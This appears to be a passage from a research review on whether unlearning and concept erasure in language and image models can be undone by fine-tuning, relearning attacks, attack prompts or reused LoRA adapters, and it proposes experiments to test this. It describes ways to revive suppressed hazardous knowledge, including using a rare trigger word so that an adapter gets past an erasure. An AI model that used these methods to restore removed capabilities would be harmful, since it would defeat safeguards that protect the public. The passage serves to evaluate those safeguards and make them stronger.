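Biology accuracy rose for all six versions, but only five of the rises suggest revival. The exception is the gradient-difference version, which scored no better than guessing on general knowledge before the training, so training on GSM8K may have just repaired a broken model. RMU with ILU gained 24 points, so ILU clearly doesn't make unlearning permanent. Wang and colleagues reported a gain of about 3 points on Zephyr, but their figure is an average over several stages of training and comes from a different model,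 so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

A higher multiple-choice score can also overstate what the model has regained. The same researcher also restored some of the biology score by deleting from the model's activations one direction that separated the unlearned model from the original. The researcher then had the model explain its answers to the questions where its answer had changed. The explanation supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. The other explanations contradicted the chosen answer, gave it no support or were incoherent. A smaller check after the GSM8K training found a similar pattern.

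However, explanations held up only moderately more often in the comparison group, at 60% to 63% on questions that the models answered correctly both before and after the intervention. Much of the incoherence therefore comes from the unlearned models themselves and isn't a sign that the recovered answers were lucky guesses. The NPO version wrote gibberish whatever the prompt, even as its score rose by more than 20 points. A higher score with an old adapter could be misleading in the same way, because the adapter might change which answer letter the model prefers without restoring any usable knowledge.

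### Training on related facts

Earlier experiments trained the model on material closer to what it had unlearned. This training could teach it the answers again, so the experiments had to keep the training facts separate from the test facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, then retrained it on 628 and tested it on another 157. When the model had learned the facts in its original training, its accuracy on the test facts returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after training on the same 628. This held for RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, at settings that lowered accuracy by no more than 5% on material the model was meant to keep.

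The 88% is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 64% on questions with four options and unlearning reduces its score to the guessing rate of 25%. A ratio of 88% then means a score of 56%, which recovers about four-fifths of the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger also tried six learning rates and kept the best result from each run, as an attacker would. An ordinary user would probably recover less.

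The results were different for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught Llama the birth years of invented people, made it unlearn them and repeated the test. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easier to undo permanently. The choice of test therefore matters, because TOFU also consists of invented facts added by fine-tuning. An old adapter might fail to restore knowledge of TOFU's invented authors but still restore biology that Zephyr learned in its original training.

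But invented facts can return when unlearning stops early. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten TOFU authors. They then trained it with LoRA on question-and-answer pairs about the same authors, leaving out every pair that mentioned a chosen book by each author. In one example, the model could again name the missing book. This retraining attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after few unlearning steps, and less often after more. The success rate also fell when retraining went beyond 40 steps.

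Hu and colleagues got similar results with public information. They collected online articles related to 15 of the hazardous questions and had GPT use them to write general background that left out direct answers to the test questions. Training on this background led unlearned models to give harmful answers again. The closest match among adapters is one trained on ordinary medical texts, which need not contain any of the forgotten facts.

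### Why does the knowledge come back?

One explanation is that unlearning blocks many facts with a single shared mechanism, which *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls an inhibitor. If fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts weakens the inhibitor, the others come back too, even though they aren't in the fine-tuning data.

Layered unlearning tests the idea with a procedure meant to build several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Retraining on B should remove the inhibitors that cover B but leave the one that covers only A. In a simple classification task, ordinary unlearning cut accuracy on A to 2%, and retraining on B raised it to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining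 raised it only to 30%. The result was similar for Zephyr with a layered version of RMU, where retraining on B revived C much more than A.

The results fit the inhibitor idea well, although Qian and colleagues inferred the inhibitors from Zephyr's behaviour and did not locate them in its weights. If the idea is right, a single chance overlap between an old adapter and a shared inhibitor could restore the model's knowledge of a whole subject.

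*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the wording of the new data matters more than its topic for restoring forgotten knowledge. The researchers made a model forget the names of ten TOFU authors, which the questions asked for in nearly the same form each time: "What is the full name of the author born in ...?" They then retrained it on either other questions about the same authors or similarly worded questions asking for different authors' names. The similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names more strongly under all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored names within a few updates, while the same-author questions restored nothing.

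Neither set contained the answers. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning a retrained reference model, which had never seen the ten authors, on the same data. The model produced none of the names at any point.

They traced the effect to which parts of the answers unlearning had suppressed most. Each answer consists of stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") followed by a name. Unlearning raised the error on the stock phrasing more than on the names, so the names were still fairly accessible once the model could begin the sentence again. When the researchers paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the answers more evenly. After 50 unlearning steps on the paraphrased set, retraining brought back no names.

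The adapters most likely to revive such knowledge would then be those that teach a format similar to that of the forgotten questions. A quiz adapter trained on the original model might make "The full name of the author is" more likely, which could help the unlearned model finish the sentence. The customer-service adapter doesn't teach such a format. But if the original model already answered in this format, the quiz adapter probably learned little of it during training.

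*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at the directions in which a model's activations vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for most of the variation across forgotten texts, and many minor directions account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed activations along the dominant directions. Retraining on 80% of the forget set then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but left changes in the minor directions mostly in place.

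Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share recovered along direction k as

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If a dominant direction has c · σₖ² · T = 3, retraining recovers 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3% in the same number of steps.

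Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, so it isn't limited to full fine-tuning. They also tried moving unlearning into the minor directions. For RMU on biology, removing the dominant directions from the loss lowered accuracy after retraining only from 49.8% to 48.7%. Filtering such directions out of the weight updates lowered it to 47.6%, and doing both lowered it to 39.5%. The explanation therefore seems partly right, but it leaves much of RMU's fragility unexplained.

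An old adapter would probably act along the dominant directions too, because most text uses them, but its training didn't push it to reverse the changes unlearning made there.

### What happens to edited facts?

Knowledge editing is roughly the opposite of unlearning: it makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights to insert a fact. It offers another check on whether later training destroys such changes. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models, fine-tuned them on common-sense reasoning questions and counted how many edits still worked. These are success rates for 100 edits made with MEMIT, a widely used editing method, on a question-answering dataset:

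| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| GPT-J 6B | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| GPT2-XL | 80.00% | 58.37% | 81.16% |

On Llama 2, LoRA cost 9.73 points and full fine-tuning 63.36. On the two older models, LoRA did *more* damage than full fine-tuning, so a low-rank change is not reliably gentler. (The paper is inconsistent about which figures belong to LoRA and which to DoRA; the ones here agree with its text.)

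The editing method also matters. LoRA fine-tuning lowered Llama 2's score by 35.37 points when the edits were made with AlphaEdit, which puts its changes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits easy to overwrite, because later training isn't penalized for changing those directions.

A model hardly needs to remove an edited fact to get better at common-sense questions, so the edits probably disappeared as a side effect of other changes. An old adapter could have the same side effect, even though it was trained on a model without the edit. Fine-tuning only the layers that the editing had *not* changed even removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. An adapter could therefore interfere with RMU even if it doesn't change the same matrices.

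The comparison is limited because a lost edit doesn't necessarily mean that the old fact has returned. CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for editing, is more informative because an edit counts as successful when the model prefers the new answer to the original one. On CounterFact, LoRA reduced MEMIT's success on Llama 2 from 100% to 94%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 47%. So after LoRA, the model preferred the original answer again for about 6 facts in 100.

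### Does relearning predict adapter transfer?

The main reason for doubt is that D′ can respond to the unlearning and D cannot. As a simple model of how much this could matter, let z be the strength of an internal feature that the biology answers and the adapter's task both use. It is 0 in the original model, and unlearning lowers it to −1. The model does the adapter's task best at z = 0.2. Each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to that value, so 30 steps close 96% of the gap.

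| Model | Start | Change from adapter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the adapter trained on it | 0 | +0.19 | 0.19 |
| Unlearned, with a newly trained adapter | −1 | +1.15 | 0.15 |
| Unlearned, with the old adapter | −1 | +0.19 | −0.81 |

The new adapter undoes the unlearning because the unlearning hurts performance on its task. The old adapter learned only the small adjustment that the original model needed. If the task worked best at z = −0.2, the old adapter would push the feature down to −1.19 and reinforce the unlearning, while a new adapter would still raise it to −0.23. On this account, relearning experiments greatly overstate the risk from an old adapter, and a company that retrains its adapter to regain quality on the unlearned model may revive more forgotten knowledge than one that keeps using the old adapter.

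The old adapter could still revive the knowledge if −0.81 were enough, as in the earlier example where the suppression signal was just above its threshold.

Wang and colleagues, however, compared NPO's change to Zephyr with the change from fine-tuning the original Zephyr, which is the same kind of change as an old adapter. The two were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.92. With ILU in place of NPO, the cosine was −0.64. The share of the unlearning that an adapter cancels is its cosine with −U times ‖D‖/‖U‖. If that cosine were 0.92, as in the NPO comparison, an adapter half the size of U would cancel 46% of the unlearning, and one a tenth the size of U would cancel 9%. Fine-tuning after NPO opposed the unlearning less directly, with a cosine of −0.41, whereas the simple model predicts that it would oppose the unlearning more directly.

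If this held for ordinary adapters, it would be the strongest evidence so far that they undo unlearning. But Wang and colleagues don't say which data they used to get the fine-tuning direction, and the result depends on it. Fine-tuning on the biology texts that NPO had suppressed would naturally point against NPO. For GSM8K, a value near −0.92 would be very surprising, because they describe the GSM8K and WMDP fine-tuning directions as almost unrelated. They expect opposition whatever the data, arguing that fine-tuning alone cannot unlearn anything. That reasoning only shows that the fine-tuning direction doesn't point along U, and it could just as well be at right angles to U.

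Relearning would be a better guide to old adapters if almost any disturbance broke the suppression. Some results fit this view. Fine-tuning on film reviews undid about as much of RMU's unlearning as fine-tuning on mathematics did. Yoon and colleagues took a model that had unlearned Harry Potter and trained it on Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Its answers moved back towards the original model's about as much as they did after training on passages about Harry. But the study measured overlap in wording, so part of the rise may come from the model writing normal sentences again. Training on Lorem Ipsum also still follows gradients, which could repair general features that the unlearning had damaged.

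Wang and colleagues also cite work in which quantization restored unlearned knowledge. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory and involves no training, so it looks like good evidence that any disturbance will do. But rounding can cancel a small U in particular. If a weight was 0.52 before unlearning and 0.54 after, both become 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place. An adapter has no such built-in tendency to restore the original. (People often run adapters on quantized models, so anyone who sees revival there should test the quantized model without the adapter first.)

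RMU's suppression survived at least some disturbances in the experiment that deleted directions from the activations, which is some evidence that it isn't extremely fragile. Deleting the direction that separated the unlearned model from the original raised the biology score of the RMU version of Llama from 28.0% to 53.9%, but deleting random directions, or a control direction found in a similar way, had no significant effect. However, an adapter changes many layers at once and may disturb the model far more than deleting one direction does.

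The views predict different results for adapters trained on data unrelated to the forget set:

| View | New adapter, trained on the unlearned model | Old adapter, trained on the original | Random change that disturbs ordinary text as much as the old adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has to respond to the suppression | Knowledge returns | Stays blocked | Stays blocked |
| Fine-tuning changes naturally point against U | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns | Stays blocked |
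| Almost any disturbance breaks the suppression | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns | Knowledge returns |

The relearning experiments give results only for the first column, where all three views agree. The answer may also vary between unlearning methods. RMU depends on three edited blocks working together, so a general disturbance might break it more easily than it would a method that spreads its changes over the whole model.

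## What do image models with erased concepts show?

People who use public image generators often train LoRA adapters to add an art style, a character or a person's face, and share them as small files. Researchers also erase concepts from the weights of the same generators, so a user could easily load an old adapter on an erased model. Searches of research papers up to December 2026 found no experiment that tested this with an adapter trained on the original version of the same model. The closest experiments either train new adapters on erased models or apply a stored erasure to models that other people have customised.

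Most image models with erased concepts are based on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of about 50 steps. At every step, the key and value matrices in its cross-attention layers turn the numbers that represent each word of the prompt into signals that steer the picture. Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that, for example, a prompt for a Van Gogh painting no longer produces his style.

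Two erasure methods appear in nearly every study. ESD (erased stable diffusion) fine-tunes the model until it treats the concept's name much like an empty prompt. UCE (unified concept editing) involves no training and calculates new key and value matrices directly. If c is the vector for a celebrity's name and c* is the vector for a general term such as "a person", UCE chooses U so that (W₀ + U)c is close to W₀c*. With an old adapter loaded, the signal becomes

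(W₀ + U + D)c ≈ W₀c* + Dc

The original signal was W₀c, so the adapter could restore it only if Dc were close to W₀(c − c*). Nothing in training an adapter on pictures of a dog would push Dc toward that value.

### Fine-tuning on other pictures

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1, then fine-tuned the erased models on other concepts of the same kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. These are the shares of v1.4's pictures in which a recognition program found the erased celebrity or object:

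| Erasure method | Celebrities, before → after fine-tuning | Objects, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

The new pictures did not include the erased celebrities, so fine-tuning revived the model's existing knowledge of them. With MACE, which combines a UCE-like calculation with LoRA training, only 20 steps of fine-tuning brought back some of ten erased celebrities.

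Portraits of other celebrities have a lot in common with portraits of the erased ones, although the paper describes the new pictures as "seemingly unrelated". This resembles the result for TOFU authors, whose names came back after training on similarly worded questions about other people. Iron Man, whom the researchers erased separately, returned less often after training on other characters. ESD's rate rose from 0% to 10%, and the highest rate for any method was 37%.

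UCE was the hardest erasure method to reverse. Training a LoRA adapter on the UCE-erased model brought back no detectable trace of the erased concepts, and full fine-tuning brought back only a little. However, UCE had barely suppressed violent, hateful and other unsafe content in the first place, so fine-tuning had little to undo there. About 65% of the pictures in this category were unsafe before fine-tuning and 67% afterwards.

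Erased objects also appeared when the prompt asked for something else. In one example, a model from which cars had been erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane, although it could still draw aeroplanes. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one test. An experiment with old adapters should therefore include prompts that don't name the forgotten material.

### The linear analysis

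To explain these results, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified diffusion model with a single matrix W. Training mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

and W has to predict the noise from the mixture. Let C be the directions that belong to the forgotten concept, and S the directions of the gradients from the new pictures. The analysis assumes that erasure has set W to zero along C. The gradient within C then has a size of at least 2√(1 − α_t)·√γ, where γ measures the overlap between S and C on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight change within C is at least

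2√(1 − α_t)·√γ / (α_t·λ + 1 − α_t)

where λ is the largest variance of the new pictures along any direction in C. The denominator reflects the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the curvature is low, the weights have to move a long way before the gradient disappears. For example, take α_t = 0.9 and a small overlap of γ = 0.01. The minimum change is 0.06 if λ is 1, but 0.58 if λ is 0.01. A slight overlap can therefore have a large effect when the new pictures hardly vary along the forgotten directions.

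This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, who found that retraining a language model mainly reversed changes along *high*-variance directions. The two results probably concern different stages of training. The curvature bound limits how far the weights eventually move, whereas Xiao and colleagues calculated how much returns in a fixed number of steps. Training is slow along low-variance directions.

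Suriyakumar and colleagues' bound doesn't establish their conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. They define γ as the *smallest* overlap with C among the directions in S. If one direction in S is at right angles to C, γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any resurgence, even if another direction lies inside C. With varied training pictures, S would almost always contain a direction at right angles to C.

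The analysis also assumes that training starts from the erased weights, but an old adapter was trained from the original ones. Consider a single forgotten direction with α_t = 0.5, along which the original training pictures had a variance of 1. The best weight is 0.71, and erasure lowers it to 0. From the paper's formulas, the gradient at the erased weight is −1.41, whatever the new pictures are. At the original weight, the gradient is 0 if the old adapter's pictures vary along this direction as much as the original ones did, and −0.71 if they don't vary along it at all. So in this model, an old adapter trained on pictures without the concept may also work against the erasure, but its initial gradient is at most half as large as a new adapter's.

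### LoRA training after erasure

Two 2026 studies trained LoRA adapters on erased models, one with pictures of the erased concept and the other with pictures of a dog.

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to restore Van Gogh's style to versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from which six methods had erased it. They report the erasure rate, the share of pictures in which a classifier does not detect the concept. An art style counts as detected if the artist is among the classifier's ten most likely labels. The original model's rate was 0% because they kept only prompts that reliably produced the style.

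After 100 training steps, the erasure rate was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. It was 0% for CeFlune, the researchers' own method, which had started at 99%. AdvUnlearn's rate fell only from 92% to 72.5%. But UCE had started at just 43.5%, so more than half of its pictures already showed the style before any training.

These results are weak evidence of revival, because the adapters were trained on pictures that the original model had made in Van Gogh's style. The researchers had 2,000 of these pictures, but training used at most 100, since it ran for 100 steps with one picture per step. They did not train the same adapter on a model that had never learned Van Gogh's style, which would have shown how much of the style an adapter could learn from the pictures alone.

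AdvUnlearn may have resisted because it alters the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, while the new adapters changed attention layers in the network that produces the picture. An old adapter for those layers would not overlap with AdvUnlearn's weight changes either, but it could still interfere with their effect.

The other study is closer to the customer-service example. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then trained adapters on the erased models with four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often the models still produced a gun, first on the paper's basic measure and then under UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for prompts that bring the concept back.

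| Erasure method | Basic measure, before → after LoRA | With attack prompts, before → after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.60 |
| UCE | 0.08 → 0.10 | 0.36 → 0.42 |
| SPM | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.40 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.36 → 0.36 |

On the basic measure, most of the rises are tiny. All of its values are multiples of 0.02, which would fit a test of 50 pictures, so the smallest rises may be a single picture. This is some evidence against the view that almost any disturbance breaks the suppression. The attack results are less reassuring. ESD's rate tripled, so the dog adapter had made guns much easier to reach even though ordinary prompts seldom produced them. (A second prompt attack found the opposite for ESD, with a fall from 0.47 to 0.28.)

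ESD did far worse when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on celebrities. Much of the gap may be because celebrities have more in common with each other than dogs have with guns, but four pictures are also a very small training set. The training method matters too, since DreamBooth, another way to teach a model a new subject from a few pictures, raised ESD's basic rate to 0.24 with the same dog.

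Li, Xiong and colleagues also came close to running the missing experiment. They fine-tuned the *original* model on subjects unrelated to guns, using LoRA among other methods, but only to find which attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) changed least. They did not load the resulting adapters on an erased model. Their erasure method, SHACE, leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes its changes elsewhere. After DreamBooth training, its basic rate was 0.06, compared with 0.34 when the same method could change every head.

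However, stability may not be the reason. Protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave 0.04, slightly better than SHACE, although SHACE did better against attack prompts. The design could even be a disadvantage for old adapters, because it moves the erasure out of the heads that ordinary fine-tuning leaves alone and into heads that an old adapter is more likely to have changed.

### Supplied or revived?

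An old adapter trained on Van Gogh paintings could itself add the style to a model that had erased it, but one trained on dogs could bring the style back only if the model still had it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, point out that personalisation techniques, which teach a model new subjects, can undo erasure by reteaching erased ones. They fine-tuned models whose concepts had been erased with UCE and ESD, and found that the concepts often returned in convincing detail. However, when the training pictures show the erased concept, its return doesn't reveal whether the model still had it.

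In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate the two. They trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, using six pictures of the erased concept that they expanded to 33 by blending. In one experiment, the erased concept was nudity, and they trained each adapter on pictures of only one sex and tested it on the other. On the model erased with ESD, training on women raised a detector's count of male genitalia in 100 pictures of men from 1 to 22, compared with 24 for the original model. Training on men raised the count of female breasts in pictures of women from 39 to 158, the same as for the original model.

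The adapters could have learned to show people without clothes from their training pictures, but not the anatomy of the sex missing from those pictures. That anatomy must have come from the erased model, which is good evidence that the adapters revived erased knowledge. However, these adapters were trained to undo the erasure, unlike adapters trained on the original model.

For other concepts, Polowczyk and colleagues measured the share of the lost performance that came back:

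recovery = (after training − erased) / (original − erased)

For parachutes, recovery was 81% after ESD and 85% after SalUn, but only 4% after AdvUnlearn and 0% after ScissorHands. AdvUnlearn thus resisted new adapters in both this study and the Van Gogh experiment. ScissorHands' result is less impressive because the method also badly damaged ordinary pictures when it erased nudity, and a model that produces poor pictures in general will also produce poor pictures of an erased concept.

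The same paper combined two adapters on one erased model. MACE had erased several celebrities, and the researchers trained one adapter on the erased model to restore Amy Adams and another to restore Andrew Garfield. They then added a weighted average of the two:

D = a·D₁ + (1 − a)·D₂

Both celebrities reappeared in the sample pictures, but the paper gives no recognition rates. With a = 0.5, each adapter is applied at half strength, so the combination could have failed because both were too weak. It may have worked partly because both adapters had learned to counter the same erasure, so their shared parts would add up. Two adapters trained on the original model would share such a part only by chance.

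### Erasure stored as an adapter

Weight changes can be added in any order with the same result. Loading an erasure made for the original model onto a customised model gives W₀ + D + U, the same matrix as loading the customisation onto the erased model, W₀ + U + D. So if both changes were trained on the same original, tests of whether an erasure survives on customised models also show what happens when the customisation is added second.

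Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, designed an erasure that users can move in this way. Their method, SPM, trains a rank-one change for each concept and each layer it covers:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx)·v_sig

The vector v_reg determines how strongly the layer's input x triggers the erasure, and v_sig is the correction to the output. The researchers trained these adapters on Stable Diffusion v1.4, then loaded them without further training into v1.5 and three popular customised models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. The erasure still worked in the sample pictures, but the paper gives no success rates.

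A few good samples are weak evidence, because SPM often fails even on the model it was made for. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, 46.5% of the pictures made with SPM still showed Van Gogh's style before anyone tried to restore it. The customised models are complete checkpoints, whose makers may have changed much more than a LoRA adapter would. The transfer experiments did not combine SPM with users' own LoRA adapters.

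SPM's tests with several erasures are more informative, because they add separately trained adapters to one model and report numbers. Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy, then added an adapter that erases Mickey Mouse and another that erases SpongeBob. CLIP rated how well the pictures matched "Snoopy":

| Model | Match with "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| Original | 74.43 |
| Snoopy adapter | 55.48 |
| Snoopy and Mickey adapters | 55.11 |
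| Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob adapters | 53.72 |

The Mickey adapter was trained on the original model without accounting for the Snoopy erasure, so applying it to a model with Snoopy erased is like applying an old adapter to an unlearned model. It did not bring Snoopy back. This is the closest the image literature comes to a direct measurement, and it fits the expectation that changes made for different purposes mostly don't interfere with each other. In CATA's experiments on CLIP, however, erased classes partly returned when the model later unlearned other classes.

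SPM has two safeguards that a user's adapter would lack. Its training penalises any effect on other concepts, and during use it scales each adapter by how closely the prompt matches the adapter's concept. For example, it weakens the Mickey adapter when the prompt is about Snoopy. A style adapter normally runs at full strength whatever the prompt.

The scaling could also let an old adapter get around the erasure. DreamBooth links a new subject to a rare, otherwise meaningless word. If a user had trained an adapter on Van Gogh paintings with such a word in place of his name, a prompt with that word might barely activate SPM, while the old adapter supplied the style. This could work even if the erased model retained no knowledge of the style, but nobody seems to have tested it.

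*TRACE* (2025) also stores part of its erasure as a LoRA adapter, but trains it on a model that has already had some of the concept removed. Switching that adapter off leaves the first part of the erasure in place. In the paper's final tests, the adapter was merged into the weights, so a LoRA adapter trained on the original model would be applied to a model with the whole erasure in place.

### Differences from language models

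Many methods for erasing concepts from image models mainly change how the model responds to a concept's name. Stable Diffusion has a separate text encoder and cross-attention layers, so a method can disconnect "Van Gogh" from the style without removing the model's ability to paint swirling skies. An adapter can then reach the style another way, such as through a new word. A language model doesn't have separate parts for reading the question and producing the answer, so a new word for a virus, for example, would not necessarily avoid RMU's disruption.

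Visual concepts also share more parts than many facts do. A model that can draw other faces needs only a few distinguishing features to produce a recognisable celebrity, and a classifier may count a rough likeness as a match. A language model that has lost the name of a toxin can't assemble it from the names of other toxins, so unrelated adapters should restore less in language models. But Zephyr's biology score recovered almost completely after training on film reviews. This suggests that unrelated training undoes RMU's suppression more easily than training on pictures of a dog undid the erasure of guns in an image model.

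The way the models generate output may matter too. An image model applies the same adapted weights about 50 times to one picture, so a small push towards a concept can build up. A language model applies its weights once for each token, but a multiple-choice test like Zephyr's needs only one answer letter. An old adapter could therefore bring back forgotten material over a long answer without changing the test score.

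## How can the question be tested directly?

Searches on 6 December 2026 again found no published experiment that loads an adapter trained on an original model onto its unlearned version and checks whether forgotten knowledge returns. The searches covered papers and web pages on adapter reuse, stacking, merging and task vectors, but not work on moving instruction tuning between models, where such a test could exist under another name.

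Most of the studies that come close to a direct test trained the adapter too late. Li, Liu and colleagues; Li, Xiong and colleagues; and Polowczyk and colleagues all trained theirs after the erasure. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) combines adapters trained separately on the same original text-and-image model, but each one was trained to unlearn something. Leaving out the adapter for one request did not restore most of the forgotten material, so the other adapters must have suppressed some of it too.

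An appendix to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It describes attaching a LoRA adapter that reactivates an unwanted capability so that unlearning can continue on it. Each time the model's weights change, the adapter is briefly applied to a slightly more unlearned model than the one it was trained on. But unlike a house-style adapter, this one is trained to restore the capability.

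### Three models and two controls

TOFU suits a first test because its questions are about invented authors, so any knowledge that returns is harmless. OpenUnlearning, a public collection of unlearning code and models, has the necessary versions of the small chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The original learned about all 200 authors, the unlearned versions were then trained to forget 20 of them, and the retrained reference model learned about only the other 180. The score is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers to 400 questions about the 20 authors.

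An experimenter would train an adapter on the original and make these comparisons:

| Model | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| Original + old adapter | How the adapter affects recall when nothing is missing |
| Unlearned + old adapter | Whether forgotten answers return |
| Retrained reference + old adapter | How much the adapter's own data taught |
| Unlearned + random update | What a disturbance of the same size does |
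| Unlearned + adapter trained afresh on it | What relearning does |

The experimenter should first confirm that the unlearned version has forgotten something. One public RMU version scores 0.834 on the authors it was meant to forget, close to the original model's 0.881, while another scores 0.001.

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, show why the random update is needed. They merged public adapters with one trained on the target task, then replaced the public adapters with random numbers of the same standard deviation. Average accuracy over 62 tasks was 67.5% with the public adapters, 67.2% with the random numbers and 65.7% with the task's own adapter alone. They tuned the strength of each adapter on task data, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. Still, a change in score after loading an adapter need not come from what the adapter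 learned.

However, random matrices with the same standard deviations as the trained A and B can have a smaller product. For random matrices, ‖BA‖ is about ‖B‖·‖A‖/√r, but it can be as large as ‖B‖·‖A‖ if training has concentrated both matrices on a single shared direction. At rank 16, the random update could therefore be a quarter of the size of the trained update. The experimenter should rescale the random update for each adapted weight matrix until its norm equals that of D.

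Two updates of equal norm can disturb a model very differently. Aharon and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far adapters shifted Llama 3.1's next-token probabilities on ten short prompts. A mathematics adapter with a norm of 16.6 scored 0.42, while an adapter made for Llama 3, with a norm of 46, scored 0.10. So it would be worth adding a second random update, scaled to shift predictions on ordinary text as much as the old adapter does.

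The fresh adapter should use the same data, rank, layers and number of training steps as the old one. It also needs its own comparison on the reference model, like the one Yoon and colleagues ran.

### What to vary

The adapter's training data matters most. Unrelated data could be customer emails or school mathematics. For adjacent data, a new set of invented authors, with questions in TOFU's wording, would be better than the 180 retained authors, because the original model already answers questions about those well and training would change little. For overlapping data, the adapter could train on ten of the forgotten authors, with the other ten kept for the test. The original also knows those ten, so D may again be small, and the experimenter should report its norm.

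Unlearning methods differ in which layers they change, so the old adapter's placement matters. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) summed the norms of unlearning adapters in each layer of models that handle text and images, and found the largest changes in layers 24 to 31. RMU edits only a few layers around a chosen one. Useful tests would apply the old adapter to all layers, only to those where U is large, and only to those where U is zero or small. If revival occurs in the last case, direct cancellation can't explain much of it.

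Ranks of 4, 16 and 64 would cover common practice. Natural choices for strength are 0.5, 1 and 2, and adding −1 would help show why an adapter revives knowledge. If it does so because D points against U, then −D should reinforce the unlearning. If any disturbance revives it, −D should revive about as much as D. Negative strengths can have real effects. In a merge of four adapters, Aharon and colleagues got their best score on a small mathematics test by applying the *mathematics* adapter at −0.5.

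To test stacked adapters, the experimenter should add them one at a time and measure both general ability and recall of the forgotten answers after each addition. Stacking can itself lower general ability. When Aharon and colleagues added adapters one at a time to an ordinary Llama model, its GSM8K score fell from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and finally 61.5%.

The unlearning methods should include NPO, SimNPO and RMU, plus task-vector subtraction as a check on the code. Adding the subtracted vector back at the same strength must restore the original model's score. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the loading.

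Combining three kinds of data, three placements and three ranks gives 27 old adapters. Applying each at four strengths to models from four unlearning methods gives 432 adapted models to score, without further training of the old adapters. The fresh controls require more training, because each unlearned model needs its own 27 adapters. It would be sensible to start from one standard setting and change one factor at a time.

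### A formula for revival

Let S be the score on the forgotten authors and R the retrained reference model. Then

revival = { [S(W₀ + U + D) − S(W₀ + U)] − [S(R + D) − S(R)] } / [S(W₀) − S(W₀ + U)]

This is the adapter's gain on the unlearned model, minus its gain on the reference model, divided by the score that unlearning removed. Zero means no revival, and 1 means that everything lost came back without the adapter's data supplying it. The scores in this example are invented:

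| Model | Alone | With old adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | – | – |
| Unlearned | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Retrained reference | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

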